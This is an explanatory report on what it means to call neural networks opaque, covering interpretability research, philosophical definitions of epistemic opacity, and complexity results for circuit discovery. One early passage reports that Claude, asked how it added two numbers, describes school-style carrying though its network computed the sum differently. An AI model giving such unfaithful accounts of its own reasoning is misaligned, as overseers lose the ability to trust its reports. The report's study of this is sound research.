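# Computational intractability and unknowability in claims that AI is opaque

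## What it means to call a neural network opaque

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers instead of on instructions that somebody wrote. Neural networks run chatbots, translate text and analyse medical scans. People often call them opaque, or black boxes, meaning roughly that nobody can explain their answers. More precisely, opacity is someone's inability to say why a system does what it does.

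People call a neural network opaque for several different reasons. The network may be too long a program for anyone to follow. An explanation may exist but take too much time or computing power to find. There may be no explanation shorter than the program itself, or there may be one, but in terms no human could understand. Money, faster computers and patience help with only some of these problems, so it matters which one a person means.

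### Weights, neurons and training

The basic part of a network is the neuron, a small piece of arithmetic with only a loose resemblance to a brain cell. A neuron takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a number called a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple fixed function:

$$a = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

The x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights, b is a constant offset, and f is often just a rule that turns negative totals into zero. With inputs 2 and 3, weights 0.5 and −0.2, and no offset, the total is 0.4, which f leaves unchanged, so the neuron's activation, a, is 0.4. Activations change with every input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends. According to *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, the weights describe the direct effect of one unit on another in every context where the two appear.

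Neurons form layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. A language model turns text into lists of numbers, passes them through many such layers, and outputs a probability for each word or word fragment that might come next.

To train a neural network, developers start from random weights, show the network examples, and compute a score, the loss, for how wrong its outputs are. Backpropagation then works out, for every weight, which small change would lower the loss. The developers' software makes all those changes and repeats the cycle a huge number of times. According to Zednik's *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019), developers decide the general architecture, the learning algorithm and the environment in which the network learns. They do not usually choose the final values of the weights, so they do not wholly determine how the network solves its problem. OpenAI,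 which builds such models, likewise writes in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) that its staff design the rules of training, "but not the specific behaviors that emerge."

*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Anthropic's Claude model adds 36 and 59. One path through the network approximates the sum, another determines the last digit, and the two combine to give 95. Anthropic's engineers did not design this method. When a user asks Claude how it got the answer, it describes carrying the 1, the method taught in school, but the network did not compute the sum that way. Researchers call an explanation faithful when it matches what the network computes, so Claude's explanation is plausible but not faithful.

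### Open to inspection, and still not understood

Anyone who has a network's file can look up every weight, run the network on any input and record every activation. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, says that such networks are fully transparent in a "straightforwardly mathematical sense". But nobody has an interpretation of the numbers. Someone who learns that a weight equals 0.0173 learns nothing about grammar or credit risk. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe activations as rich in information about the computation but opaque to a human reader because they are lists of raw numbers.

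Ordinary software can also be far too long to check by hand. In 1977 the mathematicians Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken finished a proof of the four colour theorem (four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ) with a computer program that checked 1,834 graphs and ran for more than a month. No mathematician can survey all those steps, but Duede and Davey (2024) point out in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* that Appel and Haken knew exactly what the machine was doing. They could say which graph it was checking and by what rule, because the rule was their own. Suppose someone instead trains a neural network to judge the same graphs, and it never makes a mistake in testing. An observer might be able to say which graph the network is working on, but in general could not say how it reaches its verdict.

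Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover the missing rule by explaining a network through its internal parts and how they interact. They look for features, which are properties of the input that the network represents internally, and circuits, which are parts of the network that carry out a given behaviour. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) set out both ideas while studying InceptionV1, a network that recognises objects in photographs. Some of its neurons respond to curves at a particular angle, and the researchers could see from the weights how the network builds these curve detectors from simpler detectors of lines and curves. They then set the weights of replacement detectors by hand, using only their understanding of the algorithm, and the replacements behaved much like the originals.

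A circuit from a language model can be just as easy to understand. In Python, a string must close with the same type of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. OpenAI trained models on Python code while forcing the great majority of their weights to be zero, which leaves each neuron with few connections. In one of these models, an early layer detects quotation marks and whether they are single or double. A later step finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text, where the model predicts the matching mark. This small circuit still completed the task when researchers removed the rest of the model, and the model failed when they deleted the circuit's few connections.

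Features and neurons do not always correspond one to one. Olah and colleagues found a neuron in InceptionV1 that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and they allowed from the start that a feature might be a combination of neurons. Cases like this led much of the field to give up on interpreting single neurons, though some researchers are now returning to them. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what activates each neuron and what it adds to a language model's output. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Researchers still dispute how far neurons and features differ in practice, so it is safest to keep the two terms distinct.

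A neural network can also be called opaque because of its size. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* describes models with up to trillions of parameters, most of them weights. Reading a trillion weights at one per second, without stopping, would take about 31,700 years. A person who read them all would still not know what they do together. The weights do nothing until the model receives an input, and Anthropic says a model then performs billions of computations for every word it writes.

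### Four senses of the word

Size is one of four obstacles. They need separate names because people tend to switch between them mid-argument.

- A network is *too large to trace* when every step of its computation is open to view, but there are too many steps for a person to follow.
- *Search hardness* means that a short explanation may exist, but finding it, or checking a proposed one, takes an infeasible amount of computation.
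- A network has *no compact explanation* when nothing much shorter than the network itself accounts for its behaviour.
- An explanation lies *beyond human concepts* when it uses concepts that people cannot acquire, however good the teaching.

The work of tracing a network's computations grows roughly in proportion to their number, so twice the staff can trace about twice as many. The work of searching can grow much faster. Suppose a researcher wants to know which neurons in a network make up the circuit for some behaviour, and has no better method than trying every possible set of them. Each extra neuron doubles the number of sets. A network of only 300 neurons, tiny by current standards, has 2³⁰⁰ sets, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros, which is more than the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. A cleverer method may avoid most of this work, but the example shows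 how a problem can be intractable, meaning that it is solvable in principle but the work required outgrows any feasible supply of time and computing power.

Being unknowable in principle is stronger than being intractable, because it means that a stated kind of knower could not come to know something with any amount of time, tools or computation. A network might meet this definition if it has no compact explanation for a search to find, or if understanding it requires a concept that people cannot acquire, however they are taught. Whether training ever produces either kind of network is a separate question that the definition cannot settle.

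The words "a stated kind of knower" matter because a network with no compact explanation is opaque to humans but might not be opaque to every possible mind. Humans need a summary because they can attend to only a few things at a time. A being that could hold a trillion weights in mind at once, and see how they act together, would not need one.

None of the four conditions implies the others. For example, suppose a network with a trillion weights only reports whether the number of ones in its input is odd. A person would need many lifetimes to follow its arithmetic, even though one sentence is enough to explain what it does.

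A table of a thousand random bits is the opposite case. Anyone can read it in under twenty minutes, but a counting argument proves that nearly all such tables have no complete description much shorter than the table itself.

Security software relies on hash functions, which turn a file of any length into a short fingerprint. The program for a hash function may fit on a page or two, and a programmer can follow every line. But designers aim to make sure that no method of finding a file with a given fingerprint is faster than guessing. For a 256-bit fingerprint, guessing takes about 2²⁵⁶ attempts, a number with 78 digits.

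In the remaining case, an explanation is short, true and easy to produce, but its audience can't understand it. For example, a chess expert may explain a move by saying that the dark squares around Black's king are weak. A beginner who doesn't know what a weak square is learns nothing from this.

A chess beginner can learn the missing concepts through lessons, so the comparison with chess is only partial. A network's concepts would be fully beyond human concepts only if nobody could be taught them. A concept that seems strange may just be one that nobody has learned yet. For example, one family of neurons in InceptionV1 confused Olah and colleagues at first. The neurons turned out to look for fine detail on one side of an image patch and smooth texture on the other, which seems to be a cue for the edge of an object against a blurred background. Nobody on the team had thought of that feature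 in advance, but they found it simple once they had the idea.

This casts doubt on the familiar argument that no one could ever understand a neural network because it has a trillion weights. The number of weights affects how much work it would take to understand the network, but the conclusion is that understanding it is impossible in principle. The argument needs another premise to connect the two, and the odd-or-even network shows that the network's size can't provide it.

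### To whom, about what, and at what budget

A claim that a system is opaque is incomplete unless it specifies a knower to whom the system is opaque. The philosopher Paul Humphreys included this condition in his definition of opacity, and Zednik concludes from it that computing systems are opaque only to particular agents, not in themselves. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, a 2026 paper on machine learning in astronomy, also allows that an algorithm can be opaque to some users and not to others. The knower could be one person working by hand, a laboratory with special software, or a laboratory where AI systems do much of the work.

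A claim that a system is opaque must also specify which question about the system is hard to answer. Zednik gives the example of a program that scores loan applications. A bank teller needs to know what kind of data goes in and which output to pass on to the back office. An engineer who wants to improve the program needs to identify and intervene on the internal variables that turn inputs into outputs. A regulator asks whether the program breaks anti-discrimination law. A complete answer to the teller's question would not answer the regulator's, so it would be odd to give a single verdict on whether the system is transparent.

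Researchers can seem to disagree about whether training is opaque when they are addressing different questions. Duede and Davey call the training procedure transparent. Students in a first course on machine learning often write their own version of backpropagation. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) treats learning as opaque in its own right and distinguishes this "learning opacity" from the opacity of a finished network's predictions. Both views can be correct. The rule for updating the weights takes a few lines to state, but knowing the rule is not enough to explain why a long training run led to these weights and not to others.

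Zednik notes that when Humphreys speaks of what an agent cannot possibly know, the impossibility is practical and depends on limited time, money and computing power, so better techniques can make more knowable. In March 2025 Anthropic reported that understanding the circuits behind a response took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words, and that its method captured just a fraction of the computation. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026), AI agents ran the experiments and wrote short descriptions of neurons in the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Using only a description, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a given passage, when the comparison was with random text. Predicting when a neuron fires is a smaller problem than explaining why a model gave a particular answer, so the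 two results don't measure progress on one scale, but they do show that hours of human effort are a poor measure of what is out of reach.

### When the owner won't say

Some of what people call opacity fits none of the four senses. For example, a bank might reject a credit card application and tell the applicant only that the system decided, even though the bank knows the reasons or could find them out. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity and AI*, calls this "shallow opacity" and treats it as a matter of power, because one party could give a justification but chooses not to. Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, distinguishes three kinds of opacity: deliberate secrecy by companies and states, technical illiteracy, and the opacity that comes from machine-learning algorithms and the scale at which they run.

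A model is opaque to outsiders when its company lets the public send it prompts but keeps its weights private. Publishing the weights would remove this kind of opacity, but it wouldn't make them easier to interpret. Anyone can download Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one of the models that Shone and Dunlap examined, and its weights are as hard for outsiders to interpret as for its developer. Anthropic has full access to Claude, yet it describes the strategies that Claude learns in training as inscrutable to its developers.

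Wood and Rebera (2026) make one of the stronger claims in the literature in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, a paper mainly about military uses. They distinguish systems that are opaque in practice from systems that are opaque in principle, which no human, user or developer, is in a position to understand. They hold that virtually all machine-learning systems trained on large datasets are both. The claim about practice is hard to dispute, given the number of weights.

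Wood and Rebera give several reasons for the claim that AI systems are opaque in principle. One is that the mathematics governing a system may not be known yet, but this is a practical limit of time and resources. Another is that such systems determine part of their own program without a human necessarily overseeing the process. This is true, but it doesn't show that nobody can understand the resulting program. A network that learned to tell odd counts from even ones would also have determined part of its program, and it can be explained in one line. Their remaining reason that applies to trained networks is that a network's layers may have meanings, or connections to the task, that humans cannot fully identify. If "cannot" means that no time, tools or teaching would help, this would be a limit in principle, but showing that any network has reached it would take evidence about actual networks.

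## What philosophers mean by opacity in principle

Philosophers who call AI systems opaque in principle usually borrow the idea from Paul Humphreys's work on computer simulations. A climate simulation starts from a description of the atmosphere and oceans and calculates how they change, one small time step after another. Humphreys pointed out in a 2004 book that nobody can directly inspect and verify most of those steps.

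### Two definitions

Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, turned this observation into two definitions. A process is *epistemically opaque* to an agent X at a time t if X does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements" at t (roughly, the steps that matter for knowing the result). It is *essentially* epistemically opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know them all. Humphreys thought most processes in computational science are opaque to humans in the stronger sense.

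Both definitions depend on who X is. The weaker one also includes a time, so a program can be opaque to a student in September and transparent to the same student in June. The stronger one has no t, but Humphreys allowed for change there too. Scientists run many simulations because nobody can solve the equations exactly. If mathematicians found exact solutions, he wrote, the opacity of the link between the model and its application would disappear. Scientists would no longer need the old computation, though they still wouldn't be able to follow it.

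Humphreys said only that the kind of process determines which elements are relevant. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, argues that this leaves a dilemma. If the elements of a climate simulation are large, such as the state of the model at the end of each simulated year, they clearly matter, but a scientist can look at all of them, so the simulation isn't opaque. If the elements are single additions and multiplications, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that anybody needs to.

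Zednik offers a possible solution by counting an element as relevant if the agent can cite it to explain another element or the output. In a neural network, the relevant elements may be features rather than weights, because networks often learn representations that don't correspond neatly to single weights.

### A proof nobody can check by hand

Beisbart recounts that in 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko called a proof surveyable if mathematicians can definitively check it by hand, and argued that Appel and Haken's proof of the four colour theorem fails this test. The proof rules out a smallest map that needs five colours. Any such map would have to contain at least one of a long list of arrangements of regions, but a computer showed that each arrangement is "reducible", which means that no smallest five-colour map can contain it.

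Tymoczko concluded that mathematicians who accept the theorem accept a new kind of proof, which rests partly on an experiment with a machine. Another philosopher, Paul Teller, replied in 1980 that Appel and Haken did survey every case, using a computer. The two could accept every step of the proof and still disagree, because their dispute was about whether a mathematician with a computer counts as the one doing the checking. Surveyability therefore depends on the knower's tools, just as opacity does.

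According to *Proofs Versus Experiments*, some early critics had a different complaint, which was that the proof seemed to lack structure and elegance. Someone who checked every case might still not see why four colours are always enough, and checking faster would not help.

### Which property makes a model opaque?

Humphreys and Tymoczko both worried about the number of steps. Writers have also blamed several other unusual properties of neural networks for their opacity. The computer scientist Anders Søgaard examined five, which *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* lists as size, continuity, nonlinearity, instrumentality (parameters with no set meaning) and incrementality (training on one small batch of data after another).

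Søgaard calls a network *inference-opaque* if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, an input leads to an output. It is *training-opaque* if they cannot say how the training data produced its parameters. To test whether a property causes opacity, he adds it to a small, transparent model, either a decision tree (a flowchart of simple questions) or a Naive Bayes classifier, and checks whether the model becomes opaque. A Naive Bayes classifier records how often each clue, such as the word "good", occurs with each answer, such as "positive review", and combines the clues as if they were independent.

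Size is enough to make inference opaque. Each question in a decision tree with a million nested questions may be clear, but nobody can keep track of them all. A Naive Bayes model might classify a 50-word film review as positive because four positive words outweigh two negative ones. As reviews get longer, the list of words that matter becomes too long for anyone to hold in short-term memory. But size doesn't make training opaque, because each parameter in even a huge Naive Bayes model is a simple statistic that anyone can recompute from the data.

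Continuity means that a model works with smoothly varying quantities and not just a few separate values. Continuity isn't sufficient for either kind of opacity, since a small Naive Bayes model uses probabilities and people understand it.

In a nonlinear model, the output need not change in proportion to the input. Small decision trees are nonlinear and still transparent. Søgaard also gives an example that chains two nonlinear functions of the kind found in networks:

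$$f(x)=\begin{cases}3x+4 & \text{if } x>30\\ x & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad g(x)=\begin{cases}4f(x)+3 & \text{if } f(x)>15\\ f(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A reader can work out what the chain does. Numbers up to 15 come out unchanged, numbers above 15 and up to 30 become 4x + 3, and anything larger becomes 12x + 19. A reader could not do this for a much longer chain, but Søgaard counts that as a problem of size.

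He makes a similar argument about parameters with no set meaning. Nobody decides in advance what a neuron in the middle of a network stands for. But scientists often combine several quantities into one, such as when they use mass as shorthand for volume times density, and a decision tree that uses mass is no harder to follow. A mixture of thousands of quantities would be hard to follow, again because of its size.

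Incremental training has the opposite effect to size, making training opaque but not inference. Someone could, with extraordinary luck, draw the same weights at random and get an identical network with no training history, so the history cannot be what makes inference opaque. Training is opaque because even a model with two parameters may have seen millions of examples in a random order, and its final values can depend on that order. Some incremental algorithms are exceptions, such as ID5R, which always builds the same decision tree whatever the order. Søgaard therefore finds incremental training sufficient for training-opacity only when the algorithm doesn't guarantee the same result for every order.

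Søgaard also suggests that no small model is inference-opaque, though he admits that he can't prove size is the only cause. One of Beisbart's examples, Conway's Game of Life, poses a problem for this idea. Cells on a grid switch on and off according to a few easily learned rules about their neighbours, but it is very difficult to understand how the patterns in a long run arise. Søgaard could answer that a long run is large even when the program is small. But if he counts everything that is hard to follow as large, no example could prove him wrong.

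His result also covers only what experts can say "upon inspection", and research can still explain a network that is too large to understand that way. An expert who merely looked at the trillion weights of the odd-or-even network would not know what it did, although one sentence explains it.

The case for lasting opacity may be stronger for training. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* traces the opacity of training to sensitivity to the starting weights, sensitivity to the training data, and feedback as the weights change. Removing these would change how networks learn, so the paper suggests that some of the opacity may be irreducible. This is plausible if it means that nobody can predict the outcome of training without running it. But developers can save the starting weights and the order of the data, repeat the run, and record every update. They can't read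 all the updates, though, and they may not find a shorter account of them.

### Levels, learning and data

Kathleen Creel distinguishes three levels at which a system can be opaque. A person may not know how the algorithm works as a whole, how the code carries it out, or how one run went on particular hardware with particular data. A person can know one of these without the others. For example, someone who records every activation in a run may not know what general rule the network follows.

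*The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (Duede, 2023) applies Creel's levels to deep learning. It says that the high-level rules by which such models turn inputs into outputs are impossible to identify, and that how the weights implement any such rules is unclear. "Impossible" is too strong, because OpenAI's researchers found both the rule for closing quotation marks and the connections that implement it, although only in a small model that they had trained to have few connections.

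Florian Boge distinguishes how a network learns from what it has learned. A developer could replay a whole training run and still not know which patterns in the world the finished network responds to. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, discusses a well-known case in which a program for telling huskies from wolves relied on snow in the background of pictures. Its developers needed to know what it had learned, and they could not have read that directly from even a perfect record of its training.

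Müller uses "deep opacity" for cases in which even experts cannot possibly know what a system might do. His argument is mainly about privacy. An analyst can find out what today's methods reveal about the people in a dataset, but not what future methods will reveal or what someone will learn by combining the dataset with other data. Organisations have published databases they thought were anonymous, and others have then worked out who was in them.

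Müller adds a kind of ignorance that full access to a system does not remove, because it concerns methods that nobody has invented yet. But this idea has limits. Müller himself describes differential privacy, which adds carefully chosen random noise to a database's answers and gives a mathematical guarantee about what any method, including a future one, could recover about one person. Also, what someone might one day extract from data is a different question from why a network gave a particular answer.

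### Compressing and explaining

Whether a network has an explanation depends partly on what an explanation is. On one account, to explain is to compress many facts into a few principles, as Newton's laws do for tides, falling apples and the orbits of planets. Søgaard proposes a similar remedy for inference-opacity, which is to replace a large network with a smaller model that behaves almost the same. He compares this to summarising *The Lord of the Rings* on one page. A shorter summary leaves out more or gets more wrong.

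On the causal account, an explanation identifies what caused the outcome. In the mechanistic version of this account, it describes a system's parts and how they interact. Researchers use this approach when they delete a circuit to see whether a behaviour disappears. Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning*, treats both accounts as viable and adds that an explanation must not contain irrelevant information.

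A zip file shows why compression alone is not enough. Suppose a network answers a million yes-or-no questions, and one in ten of the answers is yes, with no pattern in where the yeses fall. A good compression program can store the answers in a little under half the space without losing any, but it does so only by using the fact that most of them are no. The file doesn't help anyone see why the answer to question 17 was yes, or predict the answer to a new question. Someone could instead zip the network's weights, unzip them, and run the network on new questions, but they would only have the original network back.

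Reading every step isn't enough either. Beisbart imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who knows every calculation in a simulation and has checked them all. She may know that a variable was above 0.8 at one step and above 1 at the next, without realising that the first is part of the reason for the second. She may also be unable to say what would have happened if one calculation had come out differently. Beisbart draws here on the philosopher Alison Hills, who holds that people who understand why something happened can also work out what would follow if the facts were slightly different.

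The two accounts have different implications for a network with no compact explanation. If explaining means compressing, nobody can explain the network's behaviour as a whole. But if it means finding causes, a researcher might still explain one answer by tracing its causes, even though no summary covers all the answers.

### What "essential" holds fixed

Under Humphreys's stronger definition, X's nature makes knowledge impossible, and Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, consider several readings of "impossible". If it meant logically impossible, nothing would count as essentially opaque, because the idea of a person checking every step of a simulation involves no contradiction. If it depends on the essence of being human, philosophers would first have to agree on what that essence is, which they have long disputed. If it depends on the laws of physics, someone has to specify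 which theory of physics. Durán and Formanek settle for the common-sense reading that people have finite time, finite space and finite mental abilities.

That reading still doesn't specify how much time or what kind of help a person may have. In a passage that Durán and Formanek quote, Humphreys says that humans cannot in principle see atoms, and likewise cannot in principle have unbounded memory or unlimited computing speed. But the comparison with atoms weakens his argument, because the limit on seeing them applies only to the naked eye. Scientists use scanning tunnelling microscopes to make images of single atoms.

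The limits on reading a network also change. One person would need 31,700 years to read a trillion weights, but 31,700 people could read them in a year, although none of them would know the whole. Written records and databases make up for poor memory. If Teller is right, a person who checks something with a computer has still checked it. Humphreys himself wrote in 2004 that a computation would become transparent if it ran slowly enough for a person to examine each step. He called practical constraints, mainly the need for speed, "the root cause of all epistemic opacity in this area".

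Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, holds that opacity is essential only to the extent that the agent has no realistic way around real-world constraints. A March 2026 post on the blog Crooked Timber similarly interprets Humphreys as describing a trade-off between the value of an output and the effort of surveying the process behind it, though its author allows that some opacity may be of another kind.

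So essential opacity, as Humphreys defined and defended it, becomes a matter of how much work it takes to know something once time, tools and machine help can vary. That work may still be more than anyone will ever do, as with trying every set of neurons in a 300-neuron network, but this only makes the search intractable. It doesn't make the answer unknowable.

A network might have no compact explanation, or might use concepts that people cannot acquire, and no amount of resources would remove either limit. Humphreys mentions such concepts in a footnote about "alien categories", but his definitions give no reason to think that any actual network has either limit.

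Beisbart would leave impossibility out of the definition, because including it would imply that nobody can ever overcome opacity. He calls a method opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its results arise. This definition fits a field in which methods improve, but "opaque" alone then no longer implies a permanent limit.

### Knowledge without inspection

Durán and Formanek think people can have good reason to believe a simulation's results even if the simulation is essentially opaque, as most may be. They are reliabilists, which means they think a belief can be justified because a reliable process produced it, even if the believer can't retrace that process. For example, people can learn the temperature from a thermometer without knowing how it works.

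Durán and Formanek give four grounds for calling a simulation reliable. Its developers can check that it solves its equations correctly and that its results match the world. They can change the assumptions and see whether the results hold up. They can also look at the successes and failures of similar programs, and draw on expert knowledge. Durán has since extended this view, called computational reliabilism, from simulations to a broader range of algorithms.

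*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* defends a version of it for astronomy. Astronomers who photograph black holes collect data faster than they can analyse it, and machine learning could speed up the analysis. The paper argues that they can show an opaque method is reliable without understanding how it works, but should trust it only where other methods independently check its results. This condition is demanding because scientists may most want an opaque method where no other method works.

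Humphreys objected that a good success rate can hide rare but serious errors. For example, a face recognition program might almost always identify the right suspect but once misidentify an innocent person, who is then sent to prison. That one error hardly changes the success rate, but Humphreys thought it could be enough to show that the program was not a source of knowledge.

Durán discusses the loss of the Ariane 5 rocket on Flight 501. Its guidance software, reused from Ariane 4, where it had worked, tried to store a 64-bit number for horizontal velocity as a 16-bit integer too small to hold it. The rocket broke up about 37 seconds after launch. Durán replies to Humphreys that such errors happen when one of the grounds for trusting the program is inadequate, incorrect or missing. In this case, formal verification, a mathematical check of the code against a specification, would have caught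 the mistake.

This is a good defence of reliabilism, but it requires much more than a record of past success. Formal verification needs a precise statement of what the software should do, and developers often have no such statement for a trained network. They have to rely more on testing, which is weak evidence about rare errors. If a program passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, the usual 95% standard rules out a failure rate above about one in a thousand, but not a rate of one in ten thousand. Even that conclusion holds only if the tests resemble the conditions of actual use, which is also a problem for AI safety plans that rely on a track record.

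*Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* raises a different objection, that people who rely on a result must justify believing it rather than simply assume it is correct. If so, the users of even a reliable system need evidence that it is reliable, and members of the public usually have to get that evidence from somebody else.

Reliabilism also doesn't answer the original question. Beisbart gives the example of researchers who trained neural networks to forecast the weather using almost no meteorology. The combined forecasts of 32 networks were only slightly worse than those of a leading conventional model, and later networks have beaten conventional models. If such a network has a good enough record, a forecaster can know from it that a storm is coming, but the record doesn't help explain why the storm is coming or why the network predicted it.

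## Theorems on the cost of finding an explanation

A forecaster who wants to know why a network predicted a storm has to look for the explanation among the network's parts. Since 2020, computer scientists have proved many theorems about this kind of search. Most are about how much computation it can take, and they don't show how often trained networks have a short explanation to find. Some older theorems are about questions that no algorithm can answer for every program, even with unlimited time.

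### How to measure the difficulty of a problem

Complexity theorists study how fast the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, n. An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps is at most a constant times some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. For n = 100, n³ steps is a million, which a laptop handles in an instant, while 2ⁿ steps is about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Theorists call a problem tractable if a polynomial-time algorithm solves it, and they call the class of tractable yes-or-no problems P.

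Suppose a museum wants to know whether ten guards, posted at corridor junctions, are enough to put a guard on at least one end of every corridor. Anyone can check a proposed plan by going through the corridors one at a time, but finding a plan may take a long search. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a polynomial-time check can confirm a proposed solution. The museum's problem, which mathematicians call vertex cover, is *NP-complete*, meaning that it belongs to NP and every other problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. A fast algorithm for vertex cover would therefore give fast algorithms for many other problems, including many in scheduling and packing. An *NP-hard* problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP but may lie outside NP.

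Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-complete problem or proved that none exists, so whether P equals NP is still an open question. Almost all the hardness results below assume that P and NP differ, as most computer scientists believe.

In some problems, even checking a solution is hard. Suppose the museum has a hundred doors and wants a plan that works for every combination of open and shut doors. Checking a plan may require considering 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. Problems of deciding whether some choice works in every case are in the class Sigma-2, one level above NP. Counting problems involve finding the number of solutions, and the hardest of them are *#P-complete*. They are at least as hard as NP-complete problems, because anyone who knows the number of solutions also knows whether there are any.

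An NP-complete problem may still be manageable if its difficult part is small. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with vertex cover, which is like asking whether k guards, placed at junctions, can watch every corridor of a museum. An algorithm can decide this in about 2ᵏ steps multiplied by the size of the museum. For ten guards, 2ᵏ is only 1,024, however large the museum is. Theorists call such a problem *fixed-parameter tractable*. Finding k people at a party who all know each other does not seem to be fixed-parameter tractable. Trying every group of k takes polynomial time for any fixed k, but the exponent grows with k, and theorists believe that no algorithm avoids this.

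A problem can also be hard to solve approximately. If it is *inapproximable* in some sense, no fast algorithm can guarantee an answer close to the best one in that sense.

### Explaining a decision by its inputs

Barceló and colleagues used these classes to compare kinds of models. They imagine an author asking why a journal's machine-learning system rejected a paper. The editor might describe the smallest change that would have got the paper accepted, or give a few facts, such as its length and font size, that guaranteed rejection whatever else the paper contained. The editor could also say how often the system accepts papers that share some property with this one.

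They found these levels of difficulty, where a linear model is one that adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold:

| What the editor has to find | Decision tree | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that reverses the decision | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Smallest set of facts that guarantees the decision | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Sigma-2-complete |
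| Number of accepted inputs that share given facts | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Neural networks are hard to explain in these ways because they can imitate any logical formula. If inputs are 0 or 1, a neuron that computes max(0, 1 − x) outputs the opposite of its input. A neuron that computes

$$\max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_n - (n-1))$$

outputs 1 only if all n inputs are 1. These two neurons act as NOT and AND, and they are enough to build any formula. A fast method for answering such questions about every network would therefore answer hard questions about every formula.

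The table also shows that computational hardness is different from opacity. Finding the smallest set of facts that guarantees a decision is NP-complete even for decision trees, which people usually regard as transparent. But anyone can follow the tree's questions from top to bottom and read off a set that guarantees the decision, though it may be larger than necessary. A proof that the shortest explanation is hard to find doesn't rule out an adequate one that is easy to find.

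### Finding the smallest circuit

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look inside the network, so they need theorems about circuits. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) provided the first systematic set. Its theorems concern multi-layer perceptrons, plain layered networks like the one described at the start of this report. Language models contain such networks, so the results also bear on searches for circuits among a language model's neurons.

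Adolfi and colleagues call a set of neurons a *sufficient circuit* for an input if it gives the same output as the whole network on that input when all the other neurons are removed. Their basic problem is to find a sufficient circuit within a given size limit, which they proved is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because checking a proposed circuit only requires running it once.

One of their proofs turns the museum's problem into a network with a neuron for each junction and further neurons for each corridor. The output is right only if every corridor's neurons work, and they work only if the circuit includes the neuron for a junction at at least one end of that corridor. The junction neurons in the smallest circuit therefore show where the museum should post its guards. A fast method for finding the smallest circuit in any network would also solve the museum's problem.

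A circuit that works on one input may fail on the next. If the researcher wants a circuit C, of at most u neurons, that matches the network M on every input, the problem becomes

$$\exists\, C \subseteq M,\ |C| \le u,\ \text{such that}\ \forall x:\ C(x) = M(x)$$

The problem is to decide whether some small circuit agrees with the network on every possible input. Adolfi and colleagues proved that this is Sigma-2-complete. If each input consists of a hundred yes-or-no values, checking even one proposed circuit by brute force would take 2¹⁰⁰ runs.

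The search remains fixed-parameter intractable in general, even if the network has few layers and the numbers of input and output neurons, the sizes of the weights and the size of the desired circuit are all small. This result depends on another unproved assumption, similar to the one about groups at a party. A researcher who looked for a ten-neuron circuit in a network of 1,000 neurons by trying every set would have about 2.6 × 10²³ sets to try, and each extra neuron in the circuit would multiply that number by roughly a hundred at first.

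Barceló and colleagues did find an advantage for shallow networks on a different question. Under another unproved assumption, and with a limit on the number of digits in each weight, finding the smallest change that reverses a decision is easier for networks with 6 layers than for networks with 36. The problem is still intractable in the worst case, because it is already NP-hard for networks with only a few layers.

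Adolfi and colleagues also ruled out several kinds of approximation. No polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one. No family of such algorithms can get within every chosen percentage of the smallest size, even if smaller percentages are allowed more computing time. They also excluded fast algorithms that are wrong on only a few problems, fast algorithms that are right with high probability, and algorithms that are always right and usually fast. These results don't exclude every useful approximation. For example, a polynomial-time algorithm might always find a circuit at most twice the smallest size.

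Counting the sufficient circuits for one input is #P-complete. Researchers would like this count so they can judge whether such circuits are common enough for a rough search to find one.

### What researchers can find quickly

Some questions about a network's insides are easy to answer. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 pictures with dogs and 1,000 without, and wants to find every neuron whose activation reaches a chosen threshold on all the dog pictures and on none of the others. The researcher can run the network once on each of the 2,000 pictures and check which neurons qualify. Adolfi and colleagues call these *gnostic neurons* and confirm that finding them takes polynomial time. The method only works for a concept the researcher already has and can illustrate with examples, and a neuron it finds might respond to grass or collars instead of dogs.

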